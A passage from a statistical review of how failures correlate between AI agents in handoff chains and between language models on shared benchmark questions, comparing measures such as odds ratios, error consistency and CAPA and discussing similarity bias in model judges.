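| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |
| 95% interval | 591 to 1,098 | 104 to 173 | 90 to 129 |
| φ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| φ as a share of its maximum | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The odds ratio is about seven times as high for the same-model pair as for the different-vendor pair, but their joint failure rates differ by only three percentage points. When the first agent failed, the second also failed 92% of the time in the same-model pair and 87% in the different-vendor pair. Choosing another vendor's model would therefore have made the second agent only slightly more useful as a backup.

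### The registered hypotheses

The researchers recorded three hypotheses before collecting the data, but only in their own code repository. They planned to measure dependence with Kendall's τₐ, which for binary outcomes is twice the covariance and cannot exceed 0.5.

The first hypothesis was that failures in the same-model arm would be positively dependent. The data support it, with a τₐ of 0.43.

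The second hypothesis was that dependence would not increase from the same-model arm to the same-vendor arm to the different-vendor arm. It failed because τₐ fell from 0.43 to 0.36 but then rose to 0.38. The weaker ministral-8b failed half the missions, and unequal failure rates limit the covariance just as they limit φ. The researchers disclose that they switched to the odds ratio for this hypothesis after seeing this result. The same-model odds ratio was 6.0 times the same-vendor one (95% interval 4.0 to 9.0) and 7.4 times the different-vendor one (5.3 to 10.6). The same-vendor odds ratio was 1.2 times the different-vendor one (0.9 to 1.7).

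Both measures support the conclusion that sharing a model increases dependence. The evidence that the vendor makes no difference is much weaker, since the interval is consistent with a 70% higher odds ratio for models from the same vendor. In a secondary experiment with two agents working in parallel, the same-vendor odds ratio was 1.6 times as high, a significant difference. The researchers also tried only one substitute model from each vendor.

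The third hypothesis was that both agents would succeed on the same mission more often than the product of their success rates. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* doesn't explicitly state whether this held, but the counts clearly support it. Both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions in the same-model arm, compared with a product of 38.1%. The registration wrongly calls multiplying the rates "anti-conservative" here. When a chain needs both agents to succeed, overlap between their failures raises its success rate above the product, so multiplying is conservative.

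Another arm used grok-4.5, from a different provider, as the first agent. Of 1,901 missions, both agents failed 33 and the second alone failed another 80. The first agent failed no mission that the second passed. The reported odds ratio is about 1,490, with a bootstrap interval from 990 to 2,220. That interval is too narrow, because no resample can contain a mission that only the first agent failed. If the second agent had passed just one of the 33 missions that both failed, the odds ratio would have been about 480. An exact interval has a lower limit of about 180, which still indicates very strong dependence but gives no reason to rank this pair above the others.

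### The control pair and mission difficulty

In the main experiment, the second agent might fail because the first handed it bad work. The researchers therefore also tested groups of three agents that received each mission separately and never saw each other's output. Between arms, the researchers replaced only one agent and kept the other two on mistral-small-24b as a control pair. If something other than the substitution had changed, such as the mix of missions or the provider's service, the dependence between the control pair's failures would probably have changed too.

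The control pair's odds ratio was 159, 186 and 205 in the three arms, and none of the differences between arms was significant on any of five measures. This is reassuring but imprecise, with about 1,300 missions per arm. The comparison between the same-vendor and different-vendor arms is compatible with anything from a halving of the odds ratio to a 70% increase. The researchers acknowledge that this is not an equivalence test.

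The odds ratios are also very high for two agents that cannot influence each other. If two runs of one model receive the same prompt, only the mission links their failures. Eckhardt and Lee's formula then applies directly, and the covariance is the variance of the model's failure probability across missions. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, was low, at 0.2. The model therefore probably gave much the same answer each time, so it would almost always fail some missions and almost never fail others.

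Differences between the six types of mission could explain nearly all of this. Each control agent failed about 39% of missions in the same-model arm, and the reported overlap implies that both failed about 35.5%, compared with 15.2% under independence. Imagine that the six types are equally common and that the model always fails two of them, fails 34% of a third and never fails the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 39%, and two agents that fail independently within each type would jointly fail

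(1 + 1 + 0.34²)/6 = 35.3%

of missions. This is the most that mission type alone could produce. The same calculation for the same-model arm of the main experiment gives up to 34.7%, compared with the 36.3% observed, so mission type could account for up to 93% of the excess over independence.

These are upper limits, because *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* does not give failure rates by mission type. If the rates are similar across types, mission type explains little of the association. A Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test with the six types as groups would show how much association remains, and the researchers offer the mission-level data on request.

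### What each design can attribute to common origin

Every program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had a different author, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of common origin. Their data do show that programmers did not need to share a classroom to produce common faults, because every common fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

The agent experiment can test the effect of replacing the model because the researchers assigned the models. The arms used different missions, but drew them at random from the same six generators. Mission difficulty should therefore be similar across arms, so a difference in dependence between them is evidence that replacing the model had an effect. In the main experiment, the joint failure rate exceeded the independence prediction by 21.6 percentage points for pairs using the same model and by 19.1 points for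 pairs using models from different vendors. Replacing the model therefore removed only about 12% of the excess.

The other 88% could come from missions that are hard for both models, from similarities in how the two vendors train their models, or from bad handoffs. Handoffs may explain a good part of it, because substituting another vendor's model had a larger effect when two agents worked in parallel, with no handoffs. In that setup, the odds ratio fell from about 155 with the same model to 18.5 with models from different vendors.

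A new model may also be better or worse than the old one, which the researchers consider the most serious threat to their interpretation. This is a problem for the same-vendor arm, where the second agent failed 50.8% of missions instead of 37.2%. It matters less for the different-vendor arm, where the second agent failed 36.9%. Even with similar overall rates, though, one model may be better at arithmetic and the other at applying policies.

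The researchers propose a follow-up with two models matched on failure rate. This would separate a model's identity from its overall ability, but some missions would still be harder than others. To measure the effect of mission difficulty, an experimenter could give every arm the same missions and run each model several times on each one. The experimenter could then estimate how each model's failure probability varies between missions and how much of that variation the models share.

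## Studies of language models answering the same questions

Public leaderboards hold the answers of hundreds of language models to the same multiple-choice questions, so researchers can look for shared failures in existing data. Three recent studies do this and conclude that models' errors are related. However, each study tests a different null hypothesis, so a positive result means something different in each.

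### Agreement on the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly. The data cover 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

A Helm question has three wrong options, so if two models both answer wrongly and choose at random, they would agree a third of the time. The average pair picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, and 97.5% of pairs exceeded the one-third baseline. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the baseline to 12.7%. The average pair there agreed 42.3% of the time when both were wrong, and every pair exceeded the baseline.

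These figures use only the a questions that both models fail, so they do not show whether the models tend to fail the same questions. Suppose two models each fail 200 of 1,000 questions. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail 40 questions together. If they do fail 40 together and choose the same wrong option on all 40, their agreement is 100%. If they fail 150 together and choose the same wrong option on 50, their agreement is 33%, equal to the baseline, although their joint failures are almost four times the expected number.

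The baseline also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others. If the most popular wrong option on every Helm question attracted about 75% of wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally, models choosing independently would agree about 60% of the time when both were wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). The average of 60% is therefore weak evidence that models share anything beyond a tendency to find the same wrong options plausible.

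Some pairs are harder to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed about 22% of the Helm questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, differing on about four questions out of 3,000. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 language models ranked real résumés. When each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get none. This measures how often the models' rejections coincide, but some of those rejections may have been correct because the applicant was a poor fit for the job.

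### From Cohen's kappa to error consistency

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built their measure on error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Error consistency is an application of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

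Two systems agree on an item here if both fail it or both pass it. The observed agreement is (a + d)/n, and the agreement expected under independence is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If J is the joint failure rate, both systems pass a share 1 − p₁ − p₂ + J of the items. Substituting this gives

κ = 2(J − p₁p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)).

Error consistency (κ) is zero exactly when the failures are independent, so a test of association also tests whether κ is zero. κ equals φ when the two failure rates are equal. Otherwise, κ is closer to zero than φ and has a lower maximum. For failure rates of 5% and 20%, the maximum is 0.35 for κ and 0.46 for φ.

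*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the probability that one system copies the other's outcome. If the first system fails at rate p, and the second copies its outcome with probability q and otherwise fails independently at rate p, the joint failure rate is qp + (1 − q)p², which gives κ = q. A κ of 0.3 therefore corresponds to copying 30% of outcomes, although real systems can reach this value without any copying.

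### How precise is error consistency?

Researchers had usually reported error consistency without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculate these intervals by bootstrapping. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items and accuracies around 75%, and no higher than 90%. When failures are rarer, some resamples contain no failures by one of the systems, which sets error consistency (κ) to zero and biases the estimates downwards.

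The paper also proposes a significance test, which draws plausible accuracies for both systems given the data, simulates independent outcomes at those accuracies, and counts how often the simulated κ is at least as far from zero as the observed one. This allows for uncertainty in the two failure rates, but for a small table Fisher's mid-p value tests the same null hypothesis without simulation.

Klein and colleagues applied their intervals to a benchmark that ranks 52 image classifiers by their error consistency with people. People remained more consistent with each other than with the classifiers, but every classifier's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original ranking and the resampled ones averaged 0.88. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 94% of pairs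 kept their order on average.

Precision is less of a problem on large language model leaderboards. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so 12,032 questions would reduce a width of 0.2 to less than 0.04. With that many questions, Pearson's test rejects independence once φ exceeds 0.018. Almost any shared difficulty would produce a φ that large, so the choice of null hypothesis matters more than sampling error.

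### Counting different wrong answers as disagreement

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both fail a question, even if they choose different wrong options. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong options as disagreement. It keeps the form of Cohen's kappa but changes how observed agreement and agreement expected by chance are calculated.

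Suppose first that each model puts all its probability on one option. The observed agreement is then the share of questions on which both choose the same option, right or wrong. For questions with k options, the expected agreement is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂/(k − 1).

The second term assumes that the models fail independently and then choose at random among the k − 1 wrong options. If s is the share of joint failures on which they choose the same wrong option, the observed agreement minus the expected agreement equals

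(1 + 1/(k − 1)) · (J − p₁p₂) + J · (s − 1/(k − 1)).

The first term of CAPA is positive when the models fail on the same questions more often than they would if their failures were independent. The second term is positive when they choose the same wrong option more often than they would by choosing at random. Because CAPA is the sum of the two, a positive value does not show which term makes it positive. When a question has only two options, models that both answer incorrectly must choose the same option, and CAPA reduces to error consistency.

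For each question, the full version multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. To calculate the expected agreement, it replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability that the model assigns to the correct option.

CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so two accurate models do not get a high score just because both are usually right. It does not adjust for shared difficulty or tempting wrong options. The score also depends on the models' confidence. For example, two identical models that choose the right answer to 80% of two-option questions have a CAPA of 1 if they put all their probability on the chosen option, 0.53 if they put 90% on it and 0.11 if they put 70% on it.

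### Independence given difficulty

Kuai and colleagues use the test described earlier, in which a question's difficulty t is the share of the other 16 models that fail it. Their index for a pair of models is the average over all questions of

(1 − t)^w × (Y₁Y₂ − P₁P₂),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and P₁ and P₂ are the failure probabilities from the two models' fitted logistic curves. With w = 0, the index is simply the excess joint failure rate. A larger w gives more weight to easy questions. The curves fitted fairly well, with an average gap of 4.1 percentage points between predicted and observed failure rates.

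The p-value is one-sided and comes from the simulation of independent outcomes described earlier. Kuai and colleagues then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across pairs and report the adjusted p-values as q-values.

The largest index was 0.0525, for Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B. The tenth largest was 0.0211, for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, with a p-value of 0.00215 and a q-value of 0.0131. A q-value is the p-value multiplied by the number of tests and divided by its rank, unless a later rank gives a smaller result. With 153 pairs, these numbers imply that at least 25 were significant. (The published q-values for the index fit 171 tests better, which would raise the count to at least 28.)

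### A separate test for the same wrong option

Kuai and colleagues test separately whether models that fail together choose the same wrong option. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they estimate how tempting each option is from the other models' wrong answers. An option's estimated popularity is

(number of other models choosing it + 1) / (number of other models that fail + k − 1).

For each question, let c be the probability that two models choosing independently among the wrong options would pick the same one, which is the sum of the options' squared popularities. Each question that both models fail adds 1 − c to a total if they chose the same option and −c if they did not, multiplied by −log c so that unlikely matches count for more. The statistic is this total divided by the number of questions. Its null distribution comes from simulating matches with probability c.

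The pair of Llama models again had the largest value, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini. The published q-values imply that at least 15 pairs are significant.

This test can produce false positives because adding 1 to every count makes the options look more equally popular than they are. Suppose one of three wrong options gets 70% of wrong answers and the others get 15% each. Two independent models that both fail will then give the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time. If only two outside models fail the question, the formula gives an average c of 40%. The gap is wider when there are more options.

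### Could treating difficulty as known create false positives?

The simulations for the index also hold each question's estimated difficulty score fixed, as if it were exact. The earlier two-group example showed that a noisy score does not fully account for shared difficulty. We can calculate how much would remain unaccounted for in a simple case with 18 models.

Suppose all the models have the same probability of failing a given question, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, and the models fail independently given that probability. The covariance between any two models' failures is then 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of m outside models that fail the question leaves 2/(m + 2) of this covariance. With 16 outside models, one ninth remains, so the pair still has 0.93 percentage points of excess joint failures, even though only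 question difficulty links their failures.

The number of questions determines whether the test detects this false excess. With w = 0 and n questions, the simulated index has a standard deviation of about 0.375/√n. For 1,000 questions this is 1.2 percentage points, and the false excess is usually too small to be significant. For 12,000 questions it is 0.34 points, which puts the false excess 2.7 standard deviations above zero. The test would then usually reject a true null hypothesis.

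The 16 outside models are also related, since they come from only six families. If they were only as informative as six independent models, the false excess would be 2.1 points with w = 0 and 1.0 with w = 1. Noise in the score could therefore explain some of the weaker significant pairs, but probably not the two Llama models, whose index is 5.3 points.

The score may also measure the wrong kind of difficulty for some pairs. The six pairs formed by Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen1.5-110B have six of the seven largest values of the index. These four appear to be base models, without the instruction tuning that most of the others received. Because the score comes mainly from instruction-tuned models, it may understate how hard some questions are for base models.

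The researchers could allow for noise in the score by fitting a model of question difficulty, using it to simulate the outcomes of all 18 language models, and recalculating the scores and curves in every simulation. The null distribution would then contain the same estimation error as the real data.

### The three approaches on one data set

The following hypothetical evaluation has 200 four-option questions, half easy and half hard. On every question, one wrong option accounts for 70% of wrong answers and the other two account for 15% each.

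| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Failures by each model | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Joint failures | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Joint failures with the same wrong option | 1 | 13 | 14 |

The next table compares these counts with those expected under each null hypothesis, assuming that the outside models measure difficulty and popularity perfectly and that each model puts all its probability on one option.

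| Approach | Null hypothesis | Count used | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Random choice among wrong options | Same wrong option | 14 | 8.7 |
| Error consistency | Independent failures | Joint failures | 26 | 18 |
| Goel and colleagues | Independent failures and random wrong options | Same answer, right or wrong | 120 | 104 |
| Kuai and colleagues, index | Independent failures given difficulty | Joint failures | 26 | 26 |
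| Kuai and colleagues, same option | Independent choice given popularity | Same wrong option | 14 | 13.9 |

The models choose the same wrong option in 54% of their joint failures, well above the 33% baseline. Their error consistency is 0.19, and Pearson's test rejects independence (p = 0.007). About two thirds of their CAPA of 0.17 comes from overlapping failures, and the rest from shared wrong options. Differences in question difficulty and option popularity fully explain these results.

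All of these results are correct, but they serve different purposes. Estimating how often a vote among such models would fail on similar questions requires counting their joint failures, whatever the cause, while investigating whether one model was trained on another's answers requires the comparisons that allow for difficulty and popularity.

### Similarity and biased judging

All three studies also examine language models as judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted mistakes they shared with that model as correct.

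Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were right. Scores rose with the similarity between judge and model, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models deserve higher scores and could also be more similar to the judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlations then fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but remained significant for every judge.

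Kuai and colleagues measure a judge's bias using its precision, the share of the answers it approves that are correct. The bias towards a model is the judge's overall precision minus its precision on that model's answers. On separate questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, this bias had a rank correlation of 0.508 with their index and 0.520 with the same-option statistic. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457.

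Part of this association could come from differences in accuracy. A judge might approve 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Its precision would then be 95% for a model that is right 80% of the time, but 75% for one that is right 40% of the time. The judge would seem biased towards the weaker model even though it treats both alike. Older models also have the largest values of the index, and they probably fail more often. Goel and colleagues' partial correlations are therefore better evidence that similarity itself affects judging.

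### Capability, vendor and model family

Studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues both find that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on their errors 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face the difference is 5 points. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

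Both studies use data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so their findings are not fully independent confirmations. Goel and colleagues think difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They also found similar trends with other measures, so the effect of confidence on CAPA probably does not explain the whole trend.

Wrong answer keys could also make more accurate models agree more often when both are marked wrong. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have the wrong key, and two models answer independently, choosing at random among the other options when they miss the true answer. If each model gives the true answer half the time, they give the same answer on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each gives the true answer 90% of the time, that figure is 68%, because most of these shared failures are correct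 answers marked wrong. CAPA rises from about 0.01 to 0.14 between the two cases.

Kuai and colleagues' index measures excess failures per question, so it tends to be small for models that rarely fail, even if their failures are dependent. The researchers' same-option test did find a significant link between GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, two of the strongest models they tested.

Most of the evidence suggests that models from the same vendor are more likely to share errors, but the size of the effect varies. Coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. The effect was not significant in a third data set, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Kuai and colleagues found some of their strongest links within vendors, but also significant links between vendors. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the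 same developer, so they cannot estimate a vendor effect, but they did find similarity across developers.

Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, beyond the effect of sharing a company. This fits the strong link between Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B in both of Kuai and colleagues' tests. However, a different architecture may not be enough to make errors differ, as Goel and colleagues tentatively concluded from models based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use.
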